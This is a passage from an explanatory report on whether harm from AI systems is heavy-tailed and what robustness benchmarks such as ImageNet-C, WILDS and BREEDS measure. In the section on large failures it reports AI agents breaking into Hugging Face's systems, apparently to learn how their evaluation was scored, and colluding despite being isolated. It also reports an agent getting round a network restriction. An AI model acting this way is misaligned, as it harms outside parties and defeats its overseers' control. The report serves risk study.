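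They differed more over existential catastrophe. Shah expects AI systems to make dumb mistakes, some of them perhaps fatal, but he thinks it would be very hard for a mistake to cause an existential catastrophe. A system would have to be trying to cause one, and with no earlier example to learn from, it would need to generalise extremely well to situations unlike its training. A system with that ability should also handle rare situations well, or at least learn from them as they came up. If Shah is right, the systems that could do the most harm are also the least likely to mishandle rare situations.

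Shah himself raised the counterargument that a system's capabilities might generalise while its alignment, meaning its pursuit of what people want, does not. Wentworth thought this roughly right because, even if unlimited data and computing power let a system predict the world as well as possible, people would still have to convey to it what they wanted. In *Alignment as Translation* he compares this to translating between two languages and finds the same "long tail of difficult translations" in attempts to do it through incentives.

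Neither Wentworth nor Shah claimed that alignment would certainly fail. Wentworth put the chance of alignment by default at 20% or more, and thought good prediction might well be enough in practice. He also said nobody had a decent model of when it would stop being enough. Shah agreed that this uncertainty, given the stakes, was a good reason to work on safety.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah wrote that if bad translations were the main source of risk, he would first try giving the AI an undo button or an off switch. He thinks this won't work because the AI is optimising for something. Hendrycks hypothesises that an agent could start optimising for the wrong thing after an extreme event, which would connect the two kinds of failure. To test for this, researchers would have to check whether an agent keeps the right goal in unfamiliar situations, which is a different question from whether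 it labels unfamiliar inputs correctly.

### Nines of reliability

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that for some losses no threshold is low enough. They measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log10(1 − p)

nines, where k is now a count of nines and has nothing to do with the exponent of a loss distribution. A system with two nines (99%) fails 10,000 times in a million uses. With three nines it fails 1,000 times, with four 100 times, and with six just once. Going from three nines to four adds only 0.09 percentage points to an accuracy score, but it prevents nine out of ten of the remaining failures.

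Conventional scores make such gains easy to overlook. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance suggests that this helps explain why self-driving cars lagged behind image generation and language processing. She argues that benchmarks measured average performance, while driving requires a stricter standard.

Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that ordinary risks become tolerable at some level of reliability, but they argue that people cannot tolerate an existential catastrophe even once, because it is permanent. They support this with a deliberately simple model in which catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate. At a risk of 1% a year, civilisation lasts 100 years on average. Adding a nine to the yearly chance of survival, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the average to 1,000 years, and another nine raises it to 10,000. They conclude that extra nines do "not suffer steeply diminishing returns".

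That conclusion holds only if AI is the only threat. Suppose other causes carry a constant risk of 0.5% a year. Cutting the AI risk from 1% to 0.1% then raises the expected lifetime from about 67 to 167 years, but the next nine, a cut to 0.01%, raises it only to about 196. The model also leaves out the effort and expense of adding nines, and each may be much harder to achieve than the last. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that total reliability is impossible. Their argument is therefore a reason to keep improving, or not to build a system that could cause a permanent loss, but it doesn't set a standard that a finished system could meet.

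### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Nines of reliability and accuracy on rare inputs both measure how often a model fails, but not how bad each failure is. Suppose two models that read prescriptions each misread 10 of 100 unusual kinds in a test. The first works in a single pharmacy, where a pharmacist checks its output and catches 19 out of 20 mistakes. The second fills prescriptions by itself in 200 pharmacies that all run the same software, so it makes the same mistakes in all of them.

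If each unusual kind turns up once in each pharmacy, and each wrong dose does $10,000 of harm, the expected cost is $5,000 for the first model and $20 million for the second. Much of the difference is due to scale, since the second model fills 200 times as many prescriptions. But it also does 20 times as much harm per prescription, because it has the authority to act without a check. Its errors are also correlated because the pharmacies share the same software, so a single kind of misreading costs $2 million across all of them.

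Raising the second model's accuracy on unusual prescriptions from 90% to 99% would cut the cost to $2 million. Having pharmacists check the model's output would cut the cost to $1 million without any change to the model. Doing both would cut it to $100,000. Robustness is thus one remedy and limiting exposure is another, as in Hendrycks and Mazeika's risk equation. They also recommend coupling components loosely, so that failures spread slowly enough for people to react.

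Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, shows mathematically why a record of right and wrong answers reveals so little about losses. If a system has a 1% chance of causing a loss above $1 million, and every such loss is only just above that threshold, the expected loss is about $10,000. If the losses instead follow a Pareto law with α above 1, the expected loss is larger by a factor of α/(α − 1). That makes it $15,000 when α is 3 and about $72,500 when α is 1.16. A forecaster can therefore be right about how often bad events happen and still badly underestimate what they cost.

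Taleb's example is Morgan Stanley, which in 2007 tried to protect itself against a "collapse" in real estate. Its position would gain from a mild decline but lose heavily from a severe one. Taleb makes the same point about forecasting in general, saying that one can be right 99.99% of the time "and still go bust".

A precise accuracy score can also leave the amount of harm uncertain. Taleb notes that a tally of yes-or-no outcomes quickly settles into a bell curve even when the losses behind it have a heavy tail. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 independent rare inputs right, the standard error of that score is only about one percentage point, but the average harm per mistake may remain almost unknown. Taleb sees a partial remedy in machine learning, where developers can train a model on a function that reflects the actual harm from each outcome. They need to know those harms to do this, which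 is hardest for the largest losses.

### Tiny probabilities and unlimited spending

If an event is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh everything else in a calculation of expected loss. The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which he derived for climate change, shows that under certain assumptions about uncertainty and aversion to risk, the expected loss from catastrophe has no limit and cost-benefit analysis breaks down. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that these assumptions would justify almost any expense. Society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of it hitting the Earth were 10^(−1,000,000).

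Nordhaus replies that fat tails alone are not enough to produce this result. The value people place on consumption must also fall towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, and fast enough to outweigh the falling probabilities. He thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

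He also proposes checking whether a decision changes as rarer events are included. A city planning for earthquakes might first consider only those likely at least once a century and forbid building within 100 metres of the fault. It can then repeat the analysis for events that come once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years, and so on. The planners can stop if the safe distance settles, but if it keeps growing, the decision depends mainly on the tail. In the capped example earlier in this section, raising the largest loss considered from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the expected loss by about 2% when k is 2.5, but more than triples it when k is 1.5.

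Philosophers have found that no theory handles such cases comfortably. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if the person accepts a 0.1% lower probability of getting them. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 trades the chance of getting anything is below one in 10^21.

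They call anyone who accepts every trade "reckless" and anyone who stops "timid". A timid person at some point refuses an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same problem arises for losses, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

One reply is that value has limits, so beyond some point a bigger catastrophe is hardly worse. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible for losses, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Another reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This also makes a person timid, since a tiny drop in probability can lead them to ignore an enormous stake. Ignoring small probabilities is hazardous for widely used technology too. Suppose developers ignore any risk below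 one in a million, and each use of a system has a one in two million chance of causing a disaster. After ten million independent uses, the chance of at least one disaster is more than 99%. A cut-off can only make sense if it applies to the total risk over a system's lifetime.

Nordhaus's most useful reply for choosing between kinds of safety work is that the decision depends on what a policy would change. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their size would be irrelevant to how much a government should spend on deflection. Similarly, a vast potential loss from AI justifies spending on robustness only as far as robustness would make that loss less likely or smaller. The size of the loss also doesn't affect the choice between two projects that would reduce the chance of the same catastrophe. If $1 million spent on robustness lowered that chance by one in a billion, and $1 million spent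 on restricting a system's authority lowered it by three in a billion, the restrictions would be the better use of the money whether the catastrophe cost a trillion dollars or a thousand trillion.

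## Is the harm done by AI systems heavy-tailed?

No published study appears to have estimated a tail index for harm from AI systems. Databases of AI incidents miss many failures and rarely record losses in a common unit. The claim that this harm is heavy-tailed therefore rests mainly on better records from related fields, theory, and a few well-documented accidents. Several of those records have very heavy tails, possibly with an index below 1, where rare events can make up most of the expected loss.

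### How researchers test for a heavy tail

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the Pareto law appears as a straight line whose slope gives the tail index. Many researchers fitted such a line to their data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman warned in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) that this can give a badly wrong index and doesn't show whether the data follow a power law.

Their own method starts with a threshold u, since few records follow a power law at every size. The researcher estimates the index from the n losses above it:

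α = n / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)]

For example, three losses of 2, 5 and 20 times the threshold give an index α of about 0.57. With n losses above the threshold, the typical error is about α/√n, so estimating the index to within 10% takes roughly 100 such losses. The best threshold is the one that brings the fitted curve closest to the data.

To check the fit, the researcher generates many artificial records from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and measures how far each record lies from its own fitted curve. A power law is implausible if fewer than 10% of the artificial records lie further from their curves than the real record does from its curve. The researcher then compares the power law with other distributions, especially the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Lognormal losses are also heavy-tailed, but their mean is always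 finite. The two distributions can look almost the same over the range of sizes in a typical record.

Most short records also understate the mean, though occasionally one includes a giant loss and overstates it. If the index is 1.2, the largest 1% of losses make up 46% of the expected total. A record of 100 losses has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and its average is then typically little more than half the true mean.

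### Data breaches, bank losses and epidemics

Leaks and thefts of personal data resemble AI failures in that both involve software that many people depend on. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analysed 956 breaches, mostly American, by the number of personal records lost. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes fitted a power law with an index of 0.7, give or take 0.1. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records and found that the index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Such large breaches were less than 10% of all events but accounted for more than 99% of the records lost. The study also found a growing maximum breach size, of about 200 million records. The mean breach size is therefore finite, but it depends on how much data the largest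 organisations hold.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, disagreed. They tried more than 20 distributions on 2,253 American data breaches and rejected all except the lognormal. They found no growth in the size or frequency of breaches over a decade, and argued that a heavy tail by itself can make some years look alarming. The two studies disagree partly because they used different thresholds. Edwards and his colleagues fitted breaches of every size and acknowledged that the largest departed from their curve, whereas the other study looked only at large breaches. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, returned to the question and concluded that breaches by outside hackers were becoming more frequent and more severe.

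How heavy the tail is also depends on the unit used to measure harm. Wheatley and colleagues cite an analysis of moderate breaches in which the cost rises as the number of records to the power 0.76. If the same held for the largest breaches, a tail index of 0.7 for records would become 0.92 for cost. If the power were 0.5, the index for cost would be 1.4, and the mean cost would be finite even without a cap.

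In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and found more than 150 failures that each hit many organisations at once. They measured the size of each failure by the number of organisations that filed claims, adjusted for the total number of claims that year. The sizes passed a test for a power law, with an index of 0.74, so a failure ten times as large is about 5.5 times rarer. A lognormal fitted slightly better, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

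Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data would occur about once every 206 years. This estimate is very rough, because its standard deviation was 621 years when they resampled the data. Ranking events by number of victims also has limits. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 came third in their ranking, although its estimated cost of $1.7 billion was the highest.

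Epidemics provide the longest record. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. From the 25 or so that killed more than about 200,000, they estimated a tail index of about 0.62. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 1.7, and doesn't rule out a finite mean. Because deaths can't exceed the world's population, they also calculated the mean with that cap and got 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with a plain average of 4.9 million. The only other records they consider equally erratic are those of war deaths and of banks' operational losses, which come from fraud, human error and failed systems.

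Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a lognormal also fits the same 72 epidemics well, and that the power law is competitive only for the 21 largest. The estimated index also rises with the threshold, as it would if the data were lognormal. A lognormal has a finite mean, which is a large difference in theory but matters little in practice. With Corral's parameters, the mean is about 25 million deaths, five times the plain average, and more than half of it comes from epidemics with more deaths than the world's population. Both models need a cap on deaths, and under both the historical average is probably too low.

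### What AI incident data can show

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, contains many more events than Cirillo and Taleb had. As of March 2026, it held 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But it is hard to measure how bad each incident was.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) comes closest to a statistical study of severity. It uses 1,498 incidents from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracker that rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, and measures how unevenly the incidents are spread across the rating levels. Ratings for environmental harm were the most concentrated, but they clustered at the bottom of the scale. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high concentration value doesn't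 mean greater severity. It also doesn't show that the harm is heavy-tailed.

Such ratings can't yield a tail index, because nobody knows how much worse a 5 is than a 1. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and 10 have a rating of 5. If a 1 stands for a loss of $1,000 and each level doubles the loss, the incidents rated 5 cost $160,000 in total, compared with about $1.2 million for those rated 1. If each level instead multiplies the loss by ten, the incidents rated 5 cost $100 million.

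News coverage of AI incidents is heavy-tailed. *RiskNet* (2026) groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, and the number of reports per incident roughly follows a power law. But this number measures journalists' attention, which may have little to do with how much harm an incident caused.

Under-reporting distorts the data further. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classifies 133 incidents and attributes its low counts of biased and gradually deteriorating models to companies not disclosing such failures. Serious cases are more likely to become public. In *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), 29 of 72 reliability failures involved death or injury, almost certainly a higher share than among all AI failures.

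If large and small incidents go unreported equally often, the estimated frequency is too low but the tail index is unaffected. If larger losses are more likely to be reported, the tail looks heavier than it is. For example, if the chance of a report doubles whenever the loss grows tenfold, that chance rises as the loss to the power 0.3, and the estimated index is 0.3 too low. A true index of 1.2 would then look like 0.9, and the mean loss would appear infinite when it is finite. If companies hid their largest losses, the tail would look too light.

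Insurers record losses in money, but they too have little data. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds too little history of AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly extreme losses tend to coincide, and recommends using data on similar events such as cloud outages. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes borrowing distributions from other fields and updating them as AI data arrive. Until then, the reliability of the assumed tail depends on how closely AI losses resemble losses in the other field.

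Controlled tests avoid the problem of under-reporting. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to each of 21 language models and had other models score the severity of each error, up to 4 for confident fabrication. Some models with nearly the same error rate differed clearly in how severe their errors were. A power law was not the best fit for any model, but a scale that stops at 4 can't reveal a heavy tail. Wang also used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were far too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. This is a reason not to extrapolate from mild failures, though the scores measure how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it would do.

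### What caused some of the large failures

Official investigations of large accidents can show whether big losses begin with a strange input, though they can't establish the shape of a tail. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports the investigation of the Flash Crash by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In an already nervous market, an investment firm used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes. The futures price began to recover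 after an automatic five-second pause in trading, and the indices closed about 3% down.

A database could record the crash as a loss of nearly a trillion dollars or as a tiny fraction of that, depending on whether it counts the temporary fall in share prices or the lasting losses. US shares were worth roughly $15 trillion at the time, so a fall of 5–6% comes to $750–900 billion, and the trillion dollars that commentators often cite is about right for the lowest point. But the market made up that whole sudden fall the same day. People who traded at the wrong moment bore the lasting losses, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

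The sale was unusually large, but traders had made two others at least as large in the previous year. The main problem was how the selling program interacted with other traders and their programs. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders that he meant to cancel, so deliberate manipulation may also have played a part.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital, the firm's system sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order reactivated it. Because the inputs were routine, a benchmark of strange inputs would probably have missed this deployment error, but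 a check that all eight servers ran the same code would have found it.

In July 2026, much more capable AI agents, which OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Researchers already knew that AI systems can exploit flaws in how people score them, so this part was a grey swan. The scale of the cooperation was harder to foresee, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files when they were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its agents until 20 July, a week after it ended. In September, the Press Trust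 of India reported that another OpenAI agent had got around a network restriction during training, which OpenAI's safeguards hadn't prevented even though this kind of failure was familiar by then.

### How heavy-tailed harm could arise

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) offers a theoretical reason to expect a heavy tail. In its model, a quantity such as the computing power behind an AI system or the system's independence fluctuates at random. When that quantity exceeds a threshold, the system jumps from a safe state, in which the loss is zero, to one in which it does damage. The result depends on how the damage varies with d, the distance past the threshold.

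His proof assumes that damage grows without limit as d approaches zero. Suppose damage is $1 million divided by d, and d is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Damage then exceeds $1 billion one time in a thousand and $1 trillion one time in a million. It follows a Pareto law with an index of 1, although d itself has no heavy tail. More generally, if damage is proportional to d^(−q), the index is 1/q.

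That assumption is hard to justify for most hazards, since it means a system barely past the threshold does more harm than one far beyond it. In Perrier's own example, the "fold" from the mathematics of sudden jumps, the system's new state is proportional to √d, so damage instead increases with d. A power law in damage then requires a power law in d. If damage is $1 million times d², and d still lies between 0 and 1, the loss can never exceed $1 million. Perrier describes the model as a toy, does not fit it to data, and leaves open what the critical quantity would be in a real system.

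Taleb describes how compounding can produce a heavy tail without a threshold. An epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its death toll has a very heavy one, because modest differences in growth compound into enormous differences in size. If growth rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of r per day, the size after t days has a tail index of 1/(r × t). With mean growth of 10% a day, the index is 2 after five days and 0.5 after twenty. An AI failure that spreads from one system to another could behave the same way until it ran out of systems to reach. Stopping it sooner would then make the tail lighter, even if no individual model became more robust.

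## What do benchmarks of long-tail robustness measure?

Even if harm from AI systems is heavy-tailed, robustness benchmarks help reduce it only when models that score better on them also fail less in rare events. The best-known benchmarks mostly test changes that are common, or merely different from the training data. Models that improve on these benchmarks also get better at handling similar changes much more reliably than dissimilar ones.

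### Corrupted photographs, hard photographs and drawings

Many of these benchmarks start from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes such as "dragonfly" and "strawberry". *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs held out of training. The corruptions imitate noise such as the grain of a low-light photo, blur from a moving camera, bad weather such as fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. Each comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of each photograph.

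To score a model, researchers first measure E(s, c), the percentage of images it mislabels under corruption c at severity s. They then compare its errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error is

CE(c) = 100 × [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

Suppose AlexNet mislabels 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of images as fog thickens, while a newer model mislabels 30%, 40%, 45%, 55% and 61%. The newer model's error rates sum to 231, which is 66% of AlexNet's 350, so its corruption error for fog is 66. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition, and lower is better. In 2019, the widely used network ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7. Its corruption error was 57 for changes in brightness but 89 for frosted-glass blur.

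Hendrycks and Dietterich picked these corruptions because they often occur in real images. They define corruption robustness as average performance, rather than the worst-case performance studied in research on adversaries. The mCE gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, regardless of how often each occurs or how much harm a mistake would do. ImageNet-C therefore tests average accuracy under everyday damage. Its highest severity is extreme, but researchers don't always use it. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering the internal representations of image models, uses ImageNet-C but omits severity 5 because it "alters images too drastically".

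ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that models get wrong. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded labelled pictures from several websites and discarded those that two ResNet-50 models could recognise. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures. A second filter, which removed repetitive mistakes, left 1,452, and graduate students picked 80 of these by hand. The full dataset has 7,500 images.

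These pictures are hard for models, but they need not be rare. The ResNet-50 filter kept about 11% of the dragonfly pictures, even though it discarded a picture if a model recognised the dragonfly in any one of ten crops. Hendrycks and colleagues also avoided rare classes such as snow leopards. They attribute some of the mistakes to the "long tail of scene configurations" and others to misleading associations, such as between snow and shovels. They estimate that their graduate students labelled about 90% of the images correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, labelled about 2% correctly.

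ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, sculptures, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected mainly from Flickr for *The Many Faces of Robustness*. ImageNet's makers told their annotators to collect "photos only", so a cartoon of a lighthouse is unlike the images used to train an ImageNet model, even though such a cartoon is neither rare nor extreme.

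### Unfamiliar breeds, hospitals and seas

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests whether a model can recognise subclasses it was not trained on. It groups ImageNet's classes into broader ones and randomly divides the members of each group between training and testing. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise a Dalmatian. The accuracy of most models fell by more than 30%, and retraining their last layer on the new subclasses recovered only part of the loss. People lost little accuracy on an easier version that used two groups at a time. The random split keeps researchers from picking a shift that suits their method, but every subclass still comes from ImageNet's list. Santurkar and colleagues say that no single benchmark can be comprehensive.

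The ten datasets in WILDS come from practical applications. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, worked with experts in each field to choose shifts such as a new hospital for tumour detection or a new camera for counting wildlife. They describe a dataset as a mixture of domains:

P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_D P_D

Each P is the data from one domain, such as a hospital, and each q is that domain's share of the whole. A shift is a change in the shares. If a hospital's share goes from zero in training to 100% in testing, the model is tested only on a domain that was missing from its training data. If the shares move from 90% and 10% to equal halves, the training data covered both domains but included relatively little data from one of them. Researchers often report the score for the worst domain to catch weaknesses under this second kind of shift. One model that identified land use from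 satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas but only 32.8% in Africa.

WILDS includes only shifts that substantially lowered performance. Koh and colleagues rejected some realistic shifts, such as recognising objects in driving scenes from new locations, because they had no appreciable effect. WILDS is therefore useful for comparing methods, but it can't show how often a change of place or equipment causes trouble. Koh and colleagues also required each shift to be solvable, because "models cannot be expected to generalize to arbitrary distribution shifts". This is sensible for developing methods, but it excludes surprises that the training data can't prepare a model for.

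The Shifts datasets cover weather forecasting, translation and vehicle movement. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added brain scans and cargo ships. The researchers trained models to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on scans from four locations, then tested them on scans from elsewhere. One standard network's score fell from 67.6% on familiar locations to 55.8% on scans from Lausanne. For the ships, models predicted engine power. The researchers divided four years of one ship's records by date and wind speed. The top wind band covers everything above force 5 on the Beaufort scale, from a strong breeze to a hurricane.

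The ship data come with a second test that gives more weight to rare events. High speed in severe weather, for example, is almost absent from real records because crews avoid it. For this test, Malinin and colleagues used a physics model to generate 2.5 million cases in which rare and common combinations of conditions are equally frequent. A simple symbolic model from the company DeepSea came last on the real data but did best on this test, with a typical error of 1,213 kilowatts compared with at least 1,458 for the neural networks.

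The reversal seems to come from the mix of conditions rather than from a bias in the physics model towards the simpler competitor. When the researchers used the physics model to recalculate the target power for the ship's real journeys, the symbolic model again came last. A ranking based on typical conditions can therefore be a poor guide to performance on rare ones. The test covers only combinations of known variables, within ranges that the researchers set.

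| Benchmark | Who or what chose the shift | Rare, extreme or merely different? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Researchers, from damage that is frequent in images | Common, and extreme only at high severity |
| ImageNet-A | Failures of ResNet-50, then graduate students | Hard for models, sometimes an unusual scene |
| ImageNet-R | Researchers, from what ImageNet's rules left out | Merely different |
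| BREEDS | A random draw among ImageNet classes | Merely different |
| WILDS | Researchers and experts in each field | Mostly different, with some groups rare in training |
| Shifts | Researchers, by place, time and conditions | Mostly different, with rare combinations in the synthetic ship data |

### How much of a robustness score is general ability?

A model that labels ordinary photographs better usually labels corrupted ones better too. Across the seven networks for which Hendrycks and Dietterich report both results, the correlation between ordinary error and mean corruption error (mCE) is 0.93. But when they counted only the extra errors that corruption causes, the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet almost disappeared. Santurkar and colleagues found that more accurate models lost a smaller fraction of their accuracy on new subclasses.

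In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for this pattern in AI safety benchmarks generally. They combined each model's results on standard capability tests into a single score and checked how closely safety scores followed it. Many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability and with the computing power used in training. They warn that developers could present gains in general capability as progress in safety. Hendrycks, who helped create several of the robustness benchmarks, is a co-author.

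A robustness score can be useful despite the correlation. A hospital buying a model wants to know how often the model will fail, whatever the reason for its reliability. But a funder deciding whether to prioritize robustness research needs evidence of gains that general progress would not have brought.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure for this purpose:

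effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from ordinary test data

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the results of many ordinarily trained models. *The Many Faces of Robustness* provides results for only two such models, which is enough to illustrate the calculation but far too few for a reliable line. ResNet-50 was right on 92.1% of ordinary photographs and 36.1% of renditions. The larger ResNet-152 scored 93.2% and 41.3%. Between these two models, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary photographs goes with about 4.7 extra points on renditions.

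A ResNet-50 trained with two kinds of heavily altered images, DeepAugment and AugMix, scored 92.0% on ordinary photographs and 46.8% on renditions. The line predicts about 35.6% on renditions for this model, so its effective robustness was about 11 points. Another ResNet-50, first trained on ten times as many labelled images, scored 93.0% and 37.2%. It beat the plain ResNet-50 on both tests but was about 3 points below the line.

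A straight line gives impossible predictions for much weaker models, so researchers usually fit it to the log-odds of accuracy, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, which keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. A model trained to resist adversarial attacks scored 74.9% on ordinary photographs and 31.4% on renditions. The log-odds line through the same two networks predicts about 8% on renditions, so this model has an effective robustness of about 23 points, twice that of the best method. Yet it was less accurate than the plain ResNet-50 on both kinds of image. High effective robustness doesn't make a model safer if its ordinary accuracy is poor, so researchers need to report the actual scores too.

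### Do improvements carry over to other shifts?

In early experiments reported in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) trained separate networks from scratch on different image distortions. Each network outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on but generally did not improve on the others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not help with uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a similar finding that training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types, and therefore discourage researchers from training on the benchmark's corruptions.

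That rule still lets researchers train on other alterations, some of which may closely resemble the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this resemblance by comparing how training alterations and test corruptions change an image model's internal features. The closer the training alterations were to a corruption, the better models handled it. They then built a set of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, and several leading methods did significantly worse on it. They also note that the extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for validation closely resemble the main ones and so offer little protection against this problem.

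Natural changes in the data, such as a different photographer or a later year, are a harder test than synthetic ones, such as added noise. Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes rarely predicted robustness to natural ones. Most methods for improving robustness gave no effective robustness to natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but this fell far short of closing the gap in accuracy between the original and the shifted test data.

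*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputed this conclusion. Training on altered images cut ResNet-50's error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%. Renditions are pictures and objects that people made, rather than images corrupted by computer. The researchers also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blur tracked performance on real blur. But models trained on photographs of North American shop fronts made roughly twice as many errors on French ones, and none of the methods helped much. No method tested improved robustness consistently.

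The two papers are easier to reconcile if whether a gain carries over depends more on how similar the shifts are than on whether they are natural. DeepAugment and AugMix change textures and fine detail, which also distinguish a cartoon from a photograph, but they don't teach a model what a French bakery looks like. Koh and colleagues even cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite pictures. A good score is encouraging about a rare event only if the event resembles the test in the respects that the method improved.

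### Had CLIP already seen the shifts?

CLIP seemed to change this in 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web instead of on ImageNet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared it with ResNet-101. Both models scored 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on ImageNet-R CLIP scored 88.9% and ResNet-101 scored 37.7%. Because their ordinary accuracy was the same, nearly all of that 51-point difference counts as effective robustness. The difference was even larger on ImageNet-A, 77.1% against 2.7%, but that dataset puts ResNet-101 at a disadvantage because it consists of images that a closely related network misclassified.

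The web contains countless cartoons, paintings and toys, so CLIP may simply have trained on the kinds of images that ImageNet leaves out. Earlier results in *The Many Faces of Robustness* hinted at this. Training on about a billion Instagram pictures improved performance on renditions, but training on a larger version of ImageNet hardly helped. Instagram includes renditions, as the paper observes, while ImageNet excludes them.

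In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on robustness benchmarks because its training data include close copies of the test images. They took LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, and removed pictures that closely resembled the test images until the remaining data were no more similar to the tests than ImageNet is. They then trained CLIP models on what was left. Scores dropped on some benchmarks but stayed high overall, so close copies don't explain most of CLIP's advantage.

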